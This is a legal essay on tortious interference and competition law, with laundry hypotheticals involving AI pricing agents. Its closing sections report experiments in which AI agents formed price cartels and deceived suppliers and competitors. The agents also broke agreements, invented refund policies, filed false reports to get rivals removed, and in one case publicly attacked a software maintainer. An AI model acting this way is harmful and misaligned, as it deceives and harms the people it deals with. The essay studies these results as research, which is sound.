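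The California Supreme Court's *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003) shows how bribery can lead a buyer to choose a worse offer. In the mid-1990s South Korea asked for bids on a military radar system. Korea Supply Company represented a Canadian bidder, MacDonald Dettwiler, and expected a 15 percent commission, worth more than $30 million. The Canadian bid was about $50 million lower than that of Loral, an American competitor, and a Korean project office had judged the Canadian equipment far superior. Loral still won the contract. According to the complaint, Loral's agent had bribed two military officers and given bribes and sexual favors to the minister of defense, who made the final decision.

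The court had to assume that these allegations were true, because the trial judge had dismissed the case before hearing any evidence. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it unlawful to give a foreign official anything of value to influence an official decision. The alleged violation of that law was enough to make Loral's means wrongful, so the court let the interference claim go ahead. It did not let Korea Supply claim Loral's profits under the state's unfair competition statute, because the money had never belonged to Korea Supply.

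Some discounts are also illegal. In the Oregon car-repair case, the insurer Allstate got a 5 percent discount from one of Top Service's competitors. State law prohibited charging customers different prices if doing so might substantially lessen competition, and a jury awarded Top Service $45,000 on this claim. Linde accepted that the jury could find the discount discriminatory, but there was no evidence that it threatened competition among repair shops or insurers, so Top Service lost the award.

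### Secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. B's formula for removing wine stains and its customer list could both qualify. A may not get the formula by theft, bribery, misrepresentation or electronic espionage, or by persuading an employee to break a promise of secrecy. But it may buy a bottle of B's stain remover and have a chemist work out what is in it. The statute expressly excludes such reverse engineering, as well as independent discovery, from its definition of improper means.

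Firms often lose secrets when their staff move to a competitor. Two lawyers spent more than five months printing confidential information about 2,200 or so clients from their firm's password-protected database before leaving to compete with it, according to LexPlug's summary of *Reeves v. Hanlon*, a 2004 case. The firm also accused them of luring away its employees. The California Supreme Court held that, to win such a claim, an employer whose staff are free to leave must show that the competitor induced them to go by an independently wrongful act. Such an act must be unlawful by some standard other than the interference itself, so merely offering someone a better job doesn't qualify.

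### Who decides what belongs on the list?

American courts agree on nearly all of these methods, but they disagree about how to judge a method that nobody has listed yet. Section 767 of the Second Restatement gives the broadest answer. It lists seven factors without assigning them weights: the defendant's conduct, the defendant's motive, the plaintiff's interests, the defendant's interests, society's interest in protecting the defendant's freedom and the plaintiff's contracts, the directness of the harm, and the relationship between the parties. An article from the American Bar Association reports that these factors "often proved too vague" to guide courts, especially in disputes between competitors. Newbern used them anyway. He understood the wish to require an independent tort, but wrote that the Arkansas court was "unwilling to go that far."

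Linde set the factors aside in the Oregon case. Top Service complained that Allstate steered insured drivers to other repair shops and sometimes disparaged its work. Linde wrote that interference must be "wrongful by some measure beyond the fact of the interference itself." Either the motive or the means could make it wrongful, and the measure could be a statute, a regulation, a rule of common law "or perhaps an established standard of a trade or profession." The trial judge had asked the jury only whether Allstate's purpose was to harm the shop, and the evidence showed that Allstate was trying to save money. The jury's $270,000 award for interference therefore could not stand, regardless of what Allstate's adjusters had said about the repairs.

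Courts disagree about whether breaking a trade standard is improper. Several states have accepted trade standards as a measure of improper competition. In Speakers of Sport v. ProServ, Speakers relied on a major league baseball rule that forbids players' agents to compete by misrepresentation. The Seventh Circuit replied that the rule protects players, not rival agents, and that breaking it is not a violation of law. Judge Posner also distrusted trade standards because people in a trade have a selfish interest in calling vigorous competition unethical. His suspicion is reasonable for rules about price or about approaching a competitor's clients, but less reasonable for a rule against lying, because banning lies does not harm customers.

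California adopted Linde's phrase but changed it to "some legal measure." Arabian thought the law should protect contracts more strongly than hopes of business, and should leave as much competition as possible free of legal penalties. He did not define "wrongful" or say whether malice alone would be enough. Eight years later, in the radar case, the California Supreme Court said that an act is independently wrongful if it breaks a "constitutional, statutory, regulatory, common law, or other determinable legal standard." A bad motive counts only if it makes the conduct unlawful.

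The Texas court had reached a similar rule in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Sturges* after surveying every Texas case on interference with prospective relations. Plaintiffs had won only a few, mostly over false statements or other unlawful conduct, so the court saw little reason for a vaguer test. Conduct that is merely "sharp" or unfair is not enough for liability in Texas. According to MoloLamken's *What is "tortious" interference with a prospective economic relationship*, "improper means" generally refers to independently unlawful conduct in most states.

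The Third Restatement also moved in this direction. For interference with an existing contract, the draft on The ALI Adviser recognizes three kinds of wrongful conduct: acting to take the contract's benefits for oneself, committing "an independent and intentional legal wrong," and acting solely to injure the plaintiff. Section 18, which covers expectations that are not yet contracts, requires the second kind. If the first kind were enough there, ordinary competition would be a tort, because a competitor nearly always wants the benefits of his rival's expected business.

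English law is narrower still. In *OBG Ltd v Allan* (2007), Lord Hoffmann, for a majority of the House of Lords, held that the defendant must intend to harm the claimant and must interfere with a third party's freedom to deal with the claimant. The third party must also be able to sue over the means used, or have been able to sue if it had suffered a loss. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted nearly the same rule in *A.I. Enterprises Ltd. v. Bram Enterprises Ltd.* (2014), a family dispute in which one brother had obstructed the sale of an apartment building. He was not liable for this tort because his conduct toward the possible buyers gave them no right to sue him. The court still upheld the award against him because he had breached his duties as a director.

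### Deliveries before dawn

These definitions give the same answer about bribery or a lie about mold, but different answers about less familiar conduct. Suppose a city ordinance bans commercial deliveries before 7 a.m. so that residents can sleep. B obeys it, but A knowingly sends its vans out at 5 and accepts the occasional fine. Twelve restaurants switch to A because its clean aprons are there when their cooks arrive. A has been honest with everyone, and its customers are delighted.

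| Definition | Are A's means improper? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Section 767 | Uncertain | A jury could weigh the illegality against A's competitive purpose either way |
| Oregon | Probably | A regulation can make the means wrongful |
| California | Probably | The ordinance is a determinable legal standard |
| Texas | Uncertain | The court spoke of "unlawful" conduct, but also of conduct "actionable under a recognized tort" |
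| Section 18 | Uncertain | The answer depends on whether breaking the ordinance is a "legal wrong" of the required kind |
| England and Canada | No | A did nothing that the restaurants could sue over |

Lord Nicholls disagreed with Hoffmann in *OBG* and would have counted crimes as unlawful means. But he did not think a courier firm whose motorcyclists win business by speeding should be liable to its rival either, because the offense is not really directed at the rival. The same is true of A's early vans, since the ordinance protects people who are trying to sleep, not A's competitors. If the fine is too low to deter A, the city can raise it.

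But B has a serious complaint, because it lost 12 customers by obeying the law while A broke it, and the fines are plainly too low to stop A. If B can sue, A has to count B's losses as a cost of breaking the ordinance. However, large firms break some minor regulation almost every day, and a rival could search for violations and claim that each one had taken customers from it. Under California's definition, only the tort's other elements limit such suits. B must still prove that the violation disrupted a relationship that would probably have brought it business.

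The results would change if the 7 a.m. rule came from the city's laundry association instead of the city council. A could deliver at 5 under section 18 and the law of California, Texas, England and Canada. An Oregon court might still find A's means improper, and so might a jury weighing the section 767 factors. Posner's suspicion seems justified in this case, because the laundries may have adopted the rule to spare themselves an early start, even if it left their customers worse off.

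### Is the strict rule redundant?

If B must show that A broke some other law, B largely doesn't need this tort for wrongs that A commits directly against it. B can sue for defamation, fraud or theft of trade secrets instead, and it can sue over its slashed tires without mentioning interference. For this reason, the Canadian court confined its version of the tort to cases with three parties, in which the defendant harms the plaintiff by doing something unlawful to someone else.

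In those cases the tort matters because the injured competitor may have no other claim. When A's driver threatens a chef, the chef can sue for assault, but B cannot, because nobody threatened B. The Texas court used almost the same example to show what its strict rule preserves. The chef may also be too frightened to sue, or content with his new laundry, while B is losing business. Korea Supply was in a similar position. The officials who allegedly took the bribes worked for the Korean government, and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act gives competitors no right to sue. Without the interference tort, the company would have had no obvious way to recover its lost commission.

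The Canadian court called this "liability stretching." The law extends the right to sue over an existing wrong from its immediate victim to the person the wrongdoer was targeting. This also helps explain *Tarleton*, where the rival ship's owners didn't need a right to the Africans' business because M'Gawley had wronged the people in the canoe to keep their trade from that ship.

The extension can help a plaintiff even when the third party has lost nothing. If, in the example of A's invented health certificate, A's linen is clean and costs each restaurant $150 a month less than B's, the restaurants believed a lie but saved money. A fraud claim by them would probably fail for lack of damage. Linde wrote that a fraudulent statement to a third party is an improper means even if the third party cannot show that relying on it harmed him. The Fifth Circuit (2011), applying the Texas rule, likewise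 noted that the plaintiff need not show that the defendant committed a tort. A's own conduct need only be of the kind that fraud law forbids.

Posner seems to have taken a stricter view when he wrote that if Rodriguez was not wronged, he could not see how Speakers could complain. The difference did not matter on the facts as he read them, because ProServ had told no actionable lie. It would matter for A, who won B's customers by lying about the certificate but left them better off.

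## When can a competitor be liable without fraud, threats or sabotage?

A competitor who tells no lies and threatens nobody can still be liable for persuading a customer to break a contract, or for agreeing with other firms to restrain trade. In some states he can also be liable for competing only to ruin a rival.

### Customers who have promised to stay

The restaurants in the linen example were free to leave B at any time. Suppose one of them, the Harbor Grill, had instead signed a contract to use B's laundry until December. If A persuades it to switch in June, A has helped it break an enforceable contract.

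English judges allowed a claim of this kind in *Lumley v Gye* (1853). Gye had induced the opera singer Johanna Wagner to break her contract to perform for Lumley, his competitor. According to a Washington appeals court opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interference with Contract or Economic Opportunity*, the judges thought Lumley's contract gave him a sufficient remedy against Wagner, but that he should also have a tort claim against Gye, who had promised him nothing. *The Interference Torts* points out that Gye's persuasion was not otherwise a tort. The court held him liable because he had interfered on purpose.

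Traynor (1941), in *Imperial Ice Co. v. Rossier*, explained why competition does not excuse inducing someone to break a contract. S. L. Coker had sold his ice business in Santa Monica and promised not to sell ice there again. He then went back into business with ice from a company that Rossier and two others owned. Imperial Ice, which had acquired the right to enforce Coker's promise, alleged that these suppliers had induced him to break it so that they could sell him ice. Traynor let the claim go ahead. He wrote that "contractual stability is generally accepted as of greater importance than competitive freedom," so a competitor needs a better reason than wanting the business, such as protecting people's health or safety.

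The rule permits ordinary trade. The suppliers would not have been liable for simply selling ice to Coker, even if he broke his promise by reselling it. A firm may also cut its prices, advertise and solicit customers in the usual way, even if some of those customers break contracts as a result. It becomes liable when it knows of a contract and actively induces a breach. Still, the rule can harm the public. In the ice case, Traynor protected a promise not to compete, and enforcing it would leave Santa Monica with one fewer ice seller.

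The second part of section 768 does not go as far as Traynor. A competitor who induces a breach of a fixed-term contract loses the section's protection, but he is not automatically liable, because the court still weighs the seven factors in section 767. Under the Third Restatement, a competitor who deliberately induces a breach to win the customer will usually be liable. Taking the contract's benefits for oneself is enough under the draft on The ALI Adviser, which became section 17 of Farnsworth's volume.

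In some states, knowingly causing someone to break a contract is not enough for liability. In a 1990 Massachusetts case, also in Open Casebook, Ronald Geltman advised companies that leased trucks. United Truck Leasing claimed that he had caused one of his clients to break its lease and go to another company, which cost United $60,000. The state's highest court held that the plaintiff must prove an improper motive or improper means, even when there is an existing contract. United lost because Geltman, though he knew about the lease, had not threatened or deceived anyone and apparently wanted only to make money for his customers and himself. The Utah Supreme Court likewise required improper means for existing contracts in 2019. In either state, A could probably win the Harbor Grill with an honest offer and leave B to sue the restaurant.

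### Contracts that a customer may end

Contracts terminable at will are harder to classify, because the customer has signed a contract but has not promised to stay in it. Liu (2020), in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc*, settled the question for California. According to the complaint, Ixchel was developing a drug for Friedreich's ataxia, a rare neurodegenerative disease, with a partner called Forward, which could leave on 60 days' notice. Biogen sold a multiple sclerosis drug with the same active ingredient. In a patent settlement, Biogen agreed to pay Forward $1.25 billion, and Forward agreed to end its contract with Ixchel. Forward gave notice, and Ixchel could not find another partner.

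Liu held that Ixchel had to allege an independently wrongful act, just as it would for the loss of a prospective relation. He reasoned that fixed-term contracts deserve stronger protection because the parties and other firms invest and take risks in reliance on them. He compared a buyer who regularly renews a one-time order with a buyer who signs a single contract for regular deliveries but may cancel at any time. In both cases the seller has no legal assurance of further sales. Liu also worried that, under Ixchel's rule, a firm that merely answered a customer's request for offers could be sued because it knew that winning the work would end someone else's contract.

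His comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't cover the notice period. Forward had promised Ixchel 60 days' notice, so a competitor who persuaded Forward to withdraw the next day would have induced a breach.

### Paying for a broken promise

Critics of the tort argue that it protects some contracts that would be better broken. Economists call a breach efficient if the party who breaks the contract can fully compensate the other side and still come out ahead. Suppose the Harbor Grill has six months left on a linen contract with B at $1,000 a month. The work costs B $900 a month, while A could do it at a cost of $800 and would charge $850.

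If the Grill switches to A, it saves $900 over the six months. It pays B $600 to replace B's lost profit, so B has as much money as it would have had under the contract. The Grill keeps the other $300, and A earns $300. Their combined gain of $600 comes from A's lower costs. But if B can get an injunction against A, or tort damages well above $600, A may never make the offer.

Defenders of the tort can reply that A and the Grill don't need to break the contract to get these gains. Together they stand to make $1,200 before paying B anything, so they could offer B $800 to release the restaurant, and all three would profit. The threat of a tort suit gives them a reason to ask. Without it, the Grill may leave, and B will have to sue the Grill for its $600. American litigants usually pay their own lawyers, so B could spend most of that sum to recover it. A court may also underestimate B's loss,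 for example if B was using the Grill's name to attract other restaurants.

This reply works best when B is willing to bargain. If B insists on $1,150, A may give up, and the city will keep using more labor and fuel than it needs. The parties can reduce that risk by setting an exit fee in the original contract.

Many contracts let a customer leave early by paying a termination fee. Suppose A's AI agent offers to pay the fee for any customer of B who switches, and assume for now that the law treats the agent's acts and knowledge as A's own. If the contract says the customer may leave at any time by paying $600, a customer who pays and leaves has not breached it. Liu's reasoning would probably protect A's offer, although Ixchel's contract had no such fee.

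The contract might instead require the customer to stay until December and pay $600 in damages if it leaves early. Leaving early would then be a breach even if the customer paid the $600. A's agent would be inducing that breach, and in California A could be liable. B could not collect twice for the same loss, because under the draft on The ALI Adviser any damages B recovers from the customer reduce what A owes. But B could still ask a court to stop the campaign.

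The way the agent approaches customers also matters. An advertisement offering to cover anyone's exit fees resembles the ordinary solicitation Traynor allowed. But if the agent has read the Harbor Grill's contract, knows the restaurant must stay until December, and writes to offer the exact sum it would owe, A looks more like Coker's suppliers. Liu noted that in California the plaintiff need only allege that the defendant knew its action was certain or substantially certain to disrupt the contract. A could hardly deny knowing this if its agent had studied the contract before writing.

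### Agreements with other competitors

Ixchel also argued that the settlement itself was the wrongful act it needed, because a California statute voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business. Liu answered that courts should apply a rule of reason to most agreements between businesses, asking "whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps." Ixchel therefore had to show that the clause was unreasonable, not merely that it kept Forward out of a line of work.

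Courts condemn some agreements with much less inquiry. In an 1892 case that Liu recounts, dynamite manufacturers had agreed to fix prices and limit output. The California Supreme Court thought the illegality of their agreement "too obvious to need argument." Federal courts take a similar view of price-fixing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. Competitors who agree on a price cannot defend the agreement by showing that the price was reasonable, and they may face criminal charges.

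A group boycott is an agreement among firms not to deal with someone. A may ordinarily choose its detergent supplier for any reason. But if A and C, the city's third laundry, both tell the supplier that they will stop buying unless it drops B, they are using their combined purchases to cut off B's supply. Courts condemn some boycotts outright, especially when the firms involved control something a rival needs, and judge others by their effect on competition.

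Now suppose A and C each let an AI agent set prices. The agents exchange messages and agree that neither will charge a restaurant less than $950 a month. AI agents have agreed on prices in experiments. If each agent's acts count as its firm's, A and C have fixed prices, even if neither owner asked for this.

But the agreement may not harm B. If B still charges $900, the agreement sends customers to it. The restaurants are the natural plaintiffs because they are overpaying. To harm B, the agents would have to do something else, such as organizing the detergent boycott to punish it for charging less. A loses its protection under section 768 if it takes part in an unlawful restraint of trade, but B must still show that it lost business because of the restraint.

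The agents might also reach $950 without communicating. Each could observe that the other matches every price cut within minutes, conclude that cutting prices wins no customers, and stop. This is tacit collusion, which the U.S. Supreme Court called "not in itself unlawful" in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). The restaurants would pay the same price as under the agreement but would have no price-fixing claim.

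The Court was not very worried that firms would use tacit collusion to pay for a price war, because they would have to rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals." That reasoning was reasonable for cigarette companies, which offered various discounts, coupons and other promotions, but it is weaker for software that can monitor public prices all day and respond to every change.

### Prices below cost

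A firm can also violate antitrust law on its own through predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out or discipline a rival and then charging more than competition would allow. *Brooke Group* is also the leading case on predatory pricing. In 1980 the cigarette maker Liggett was close to going out of business, with little more than 2 percent of the market. It introduced plain-packaged generic cigarettes priced about 30 percent below branded ones, and they sold well. Brown & Williamson, which was losing smokers to them, introduced its own generics in 1984 and gave wholesalers larger rebates than Liggett did. Liggett tried five times to beat the rebates and failed each time.

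Liggett sued, claiming that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to force it to raise its prices. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial court tripled to $148.8 million. The same court then ruled for Brown & Williamson despite the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, because a plaintiff in such a case must prove two things:

- The defendant's prices were below an appropriate measure of its own costs. The Court did not choose the measure, because both companies accepted average variable cost. This is the average cost per unit of things like tobacco or detergent, which a firm needs more of as it produces more.
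- The defendant had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses later by charging more than a competitive price. If the plaintiff sues under the Sherman Act's rule against monopolization, it must show a "dangerous probability" of this.

Liggett failed to prove the second requirement, a reasonable prospect that Brown & Williamson would recoup its losses. The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months and had meant to harm competition. But the company had only 11 or 12 percent of the cigarette market, and any rise in prices would also benefit its competitors. For Brown & Williamson to recover each dollar it lost, the industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profit, $8 of which would have gone to other companies.

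A laundry could recoup its losses more easily in a small city. Suppose A takes all 40 restaurants by charging $700 a month when its average variable cost is $800. It loses $4,000 a month, or $40,000 by the time B closes ten months later. If competition would have kept the price at $900, and A now charges $1,100, it earns an extra $8,000 a month and recovers its losses in five months, ignoring interest. B's antitrust claim depends on whether A is likely to sustain the $1,100 price for that long. If C has spare machines and can take the restaurants within a few weeks, B will probably lose its lawsuit even though it has gone bankrupt.

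The Court set these demanding conditions because a predator and an ordinary competitor both cut prices, and customers benefit either way until prices rise again. It feared that if plaintiffs could win too easily, firms would use antitrust suits to keep prices high. Hemphill and Weiser observe in *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing* that predatory pricing claims have fallen into disuse, largely because of *Brooke Group*. Conditions that are hard to prove can defeat sound claims as well as weak ones, so the decline doesn't prove that predatory pricing is rare.

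### Competing only to ruin a rival

The U.S. Supreme Court has said that even "an act of pure malice" by one competitor against another is not enough for a federal antitrust claim. A victim of malice has to rely on state tort law, as the barber did in *Tuttle v. Buck*. He alleged that the banker, Buck, had hired someone to run the new shop and used his personal influence to bring in customers.

Elliott's rule against running a business at a loss solely to ruin a rival applied to a defendant who intended to quit once he had succeeded. Elliott did not think Tuttle had alleged this, because Tuttle had not claimed that Buck was deliberately losing money or meant to close the shop. Without its adjectives, Elliott wrote, the complaint described only "an ordinary everyday business transaction." Most of the other judges disagreed with him about how the rule applied and upheld the complaint.

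The Minnesota court also had to address *Allen v Flood*, in which the House of Lords had decided that a bad motive cannot make a lawful act wrongful. Elliott quoted a Massachusetts judge, Justice Hammond, who said this statement could be read in two ways. It is a truism if "lawful" means that the law permits the act whatever the motive. But if "lawful" means only that the law permits the act when done for an ordinary motive, the same act may be unlawful when done for a worse one.

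Hammond's argument shows that the law can consider motive, but not that it should. Utah courts considered it for 32 years and then stopped. Joseph and Lindsey Eldridge looked after houses for wealthy owners, and David Johndrow was a client and friend until they quarreled. His investigators found liens, a foreclosure and an old felony conviction in the couple's past, and he emailed embarrassing information to at least nine of their institutional clients. The trial judge found the information at least substantially true, so the Eldridges could not prove improper means, but he let their claim continue because Johndrow might have acted only to hurt their business.

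Durham (2015), in *Eldridge v. Johndrow*, ended the claim and abolished the Utah rule behind it, which had let plaintiffs win by showing that the defendant's predominant purpose was to harm them. Durham objected that people often act from several motives, and that jurors had to "look into the defendant's soul" to decide which was strongest. Appeals courts could seldom correct the jury's answer. As a result, a shopkeeper who disliked her competitor could not be sure that she was allowed to undercut him. Durham, one of two justices who had defended the rule in 1994, admitted that she had changed her mind.

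The change affected cases already under way. In the Utah Supreme Court's *Sirq v. The Layton Companies* (2016), the jury had heard a good deal about a plan to drive a firm out of business. The trial judge had told jurors that an improper purpose was enough for liability, which was the law at the time, but the law had changed by the time of the appeal.

Durham's objections are less convincing against a narrower test. As she noted, New York has recognized liability when the defendant's sole purpose is to harm the plaintiff. Jurors applying that test don't have to rank the defendant's motives, because any genuine business reason clears him. The test would rarely help plaintiffs, since most people who undercut a rival also want his customers. But it could help a barber whose enemy opens a competing shop only to ruin him.

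Suppose A's owner tells his AI agent to bankrupt B "at any cost," and the agent offers the restaurants honest service at $700 a month. Because the instruction is in writing, A's hostility will be easier for B to prove than Buck's was for Tuttle. But the instruction does not prove that A had no other purpose, since business owners often talk about crushing their competitors when they mean winning sales. If A plans to keep serving the restaurants after B fails, it is acting at least partly to compete, so it meets section 768's purpose condition and would not be liable under New York's test.

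If the owner plans to shut A down as soon as B is gone, A's conduct fits Elliott's rule closely. B might win in Minnesota but would probably lose in Utah or England. Antitrust law on predatory pricing would not help B, because a firm that is about to close has no prospect of recouping its losses.

Utah courts could still use the instruction as evidence that A meant to harm B, because Durham kept the requirement of intentional interference. They would then ask what the agent did. The owner may have meant only that he was willing to lose money, but an agent could take "at any cost" to permit lies about B's hygiene or false bookings for its vans. If the agent used those methods and B lost customers as a result, B would no longer need to prove malice.

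## How do AI agents treat rivals when told to win?

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has given agents an order much like the one A's owner gave. In its Vending-Bench tests, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. BusinessDay reports that the model is told to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance.

In the solo version, Vending-Bench 2, the model starts with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, stock the machine, set prices and answer complaints. Some of the simulated suppliers try to exploit it, and others go out of business. The score depends only on the final balance, so honesty raises it only if it makes the model more money. TechFeed reports that a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

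Vending-Bench Arena adds competitors. Inc. Russia describes the July 2026 round, in which three machines stood side by side on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The agents could email one another, trade goods and send money. Each knew that the others were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Agents could also report competitors to the management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them. Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so a one-cent price difference can shift nearly all of a product's sales.

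### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes the Arena results of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied doing so several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup.

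A later Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer price agreements than before and no deception. But in one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. When a competitor called Eastport charged less than the agreed prices, Opus 4.8 warned that in a price war Eastport "would bleed out first." Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude, but it usually mentioned the risk of punishment in its written reasoning, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons.

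In June, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5 in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 initiated all the price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization." It also planned to make one competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 finished behind both other models.

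The July round matched Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Sol proposed the first price agreement, under which nobody would sell a drink for less than $2.15 a bottle. The agents paid $1.50 a bottle. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so the next day it also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the management, asking it to intervene or to fine or disqualify Opus 5, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

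Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. It tried to divide the market by product, and it offered competitors wholesale discounts only if they kept their retail prices at levels it chose. It also broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, but later made similar proposals. Sol won with an average of about $7,400, Opus 5 made about $7,000, and Kimi made about $3,200.

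In September, Andon Labs tested three newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. Its write-up, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), reports that none of them colluded in four Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

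However, all three models deceived suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused, so Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Grok 4.7 lied to competitors as well as suppliers.

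Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This rule probably misses some lies, but it makes the recorded ones hard to dismiss as mistakes.

A firm cannot safely predict how a new model will behave from how an older one did. Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors, Opus 5 colluded in every game, and Opus 5.5 did not collude at all. GPT-5.5 quoted suppliers accurate prices, but GPT-6 Sol invented some. A model can also profit without lying. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied in the test, leads the solo rankings in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,514.70.

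### Twenty models at Harvard

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied a wider range of models with Andon Labs. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes their experiments with 20 commercially available models, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. In some runs an agent worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email one another. The researchers did not tell the agents either to break or to obey legal or ethical rules.

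Three agents formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one of them discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war." Agents also invented company policies to avoid giving refunds. Each agent paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the text it processed, so thinking about a complaint cost money. Over time, agents came to dismiss most refund requests, often without reviewing them.

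Soltes said agents had behaved this way deliberately, to make more profit. Their written reasoning supports his claim, although a model's reasoning may not fully explain what it does. The study was still under peer review when the Gazette described it. The researchers also worked with Andon Labs, so the study supports the company's findings less independently than a separate simulation would.

### Reporting a competitor to get rid of it

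Management never acted on complaints in the July test. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, examined what agents do when a complaint can remove a competitor. They built three simulations:

- Marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users.
- Pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and the one whose answer more users preferred won the round.
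- Fishing agents shared a lake, which they could empty by catching too much.

Each simulation had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report one another for breaking them. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent, and nobody checked whether it was true.

Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt created some of these by giving a model extra training on harmful advice or insecure code, which had nothing to do with competition. They told these agents to follow the rules, but the agents broke them much more often than the good agents did. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these agents also filed a much larger share of false reports. Some wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors. The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

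In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Overfishing harms everyone on the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offenders. In marketing, an agent gains by removing any competitor, guilty or innocent. Laundries are in much the same position, because laundry A would profit if a booking platform removed laundry B, even if B had followed the platform's rules.

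Ye and Steinhardt also created bad agents using only instructions. Telling agents to win at all costs raised false reports only modestly in the marketing and chatbot simulations, but adding a hint about misusing reports brought the rate close to that of the specially trained agents. In the fishing simulation, even without the hint, agents told to win accused one another so freely that most were gone within three rounds.

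Ordinary commercial training might also teach an agent to deceive. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied models trained to win over customers and other audiences. Ye and Steinhardt cite it as evidence that agents optimizing for engagement learn to post misleading content. Suppose A trains its agent on the emails that won the most restaurants, and some of those emails exaggerated B's hygiene problems. The training will reinforce the exaggeration along with the good writing, even though nobody at A asked the agent to lie.

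### An attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, a software maintainer named Shambaugh reported that an AI agent had publicly attacked him. Maintainers decide which changes a shared software project accepts. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), Shambaugh's project rejected the agent's code, and the agent then wrote and published a personal "hit piece" about him. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, submit code, answer comments and write a blog with few instructions, and had not read the post before it appeared.

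Shambaugh and the agent were not competing for customers, so section 768 does not apply. The main question would be whether the post was defamatory.

The incident is still relevant to competition because it happened outside a simulation, and reportedly nobody had told the agent to attack anyone. An agent that sells linen might meet similar obstacles, such as a restaurant reviewer who recommends B. But this is a single incident, and the public knows about the agent's instructions through secondhand reports.

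### Which of these acts were improper?

Andon Labs recorded anything that looked like misconduct, whether or not it harmed a competitor. The table applies the narrower distinctions of the competitor's privilege to the agents' main acts, as if human managers had done them in a real market. It does not address who would be liable for an agent's act.

| Act | Improper means? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
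| Inventing a lower quote to bargain with a supplier | Yes | It is a misrepresentation, though mainly a wrong to the supplier |
| Agreeing on a minimum price | Yes | It is an unlawful restraint of trade |
| Charging $2.14 when the cartel's minimum is $2.15 | Ordinarily no | It is price competition |
| Threatening a price war to restore the cartel's price | Yes | The threat enforces price-fixing |
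| Selling a competitor stock at a high markup | No | The competitor can refuse the offer |
| Sending a competitor to an expensive supplier | Depends | It is improper if the agent lied about the supplier |
| Giving a competitor a wholesale discount if he keeps his retail prices up | Probably | The two sellers are agreeing on prices |
| Filing a false report to have a competitor removed | Yes | It is a harmful falsehood about the competitor |
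| Ignoring valid refund requests | Uncertain | It wrongs the customers, and a competitor's claim would be weak |

Opus 5.5's soda quote closely fits the elements of fraud. The claim about the price was false, and the model had the true figure available. It used the claim to get a discount, and the supplier relied on it. A competing vending operator would have a much weaker case, because although cheaper soda might help Opus 5.5 take the operator's customers, the model would not have lied to them. The lie occurred in a solo run with no competitor to harm, so it is evidence that the model would deceive for profit, but only indirect evidence of how it would treat a rival.

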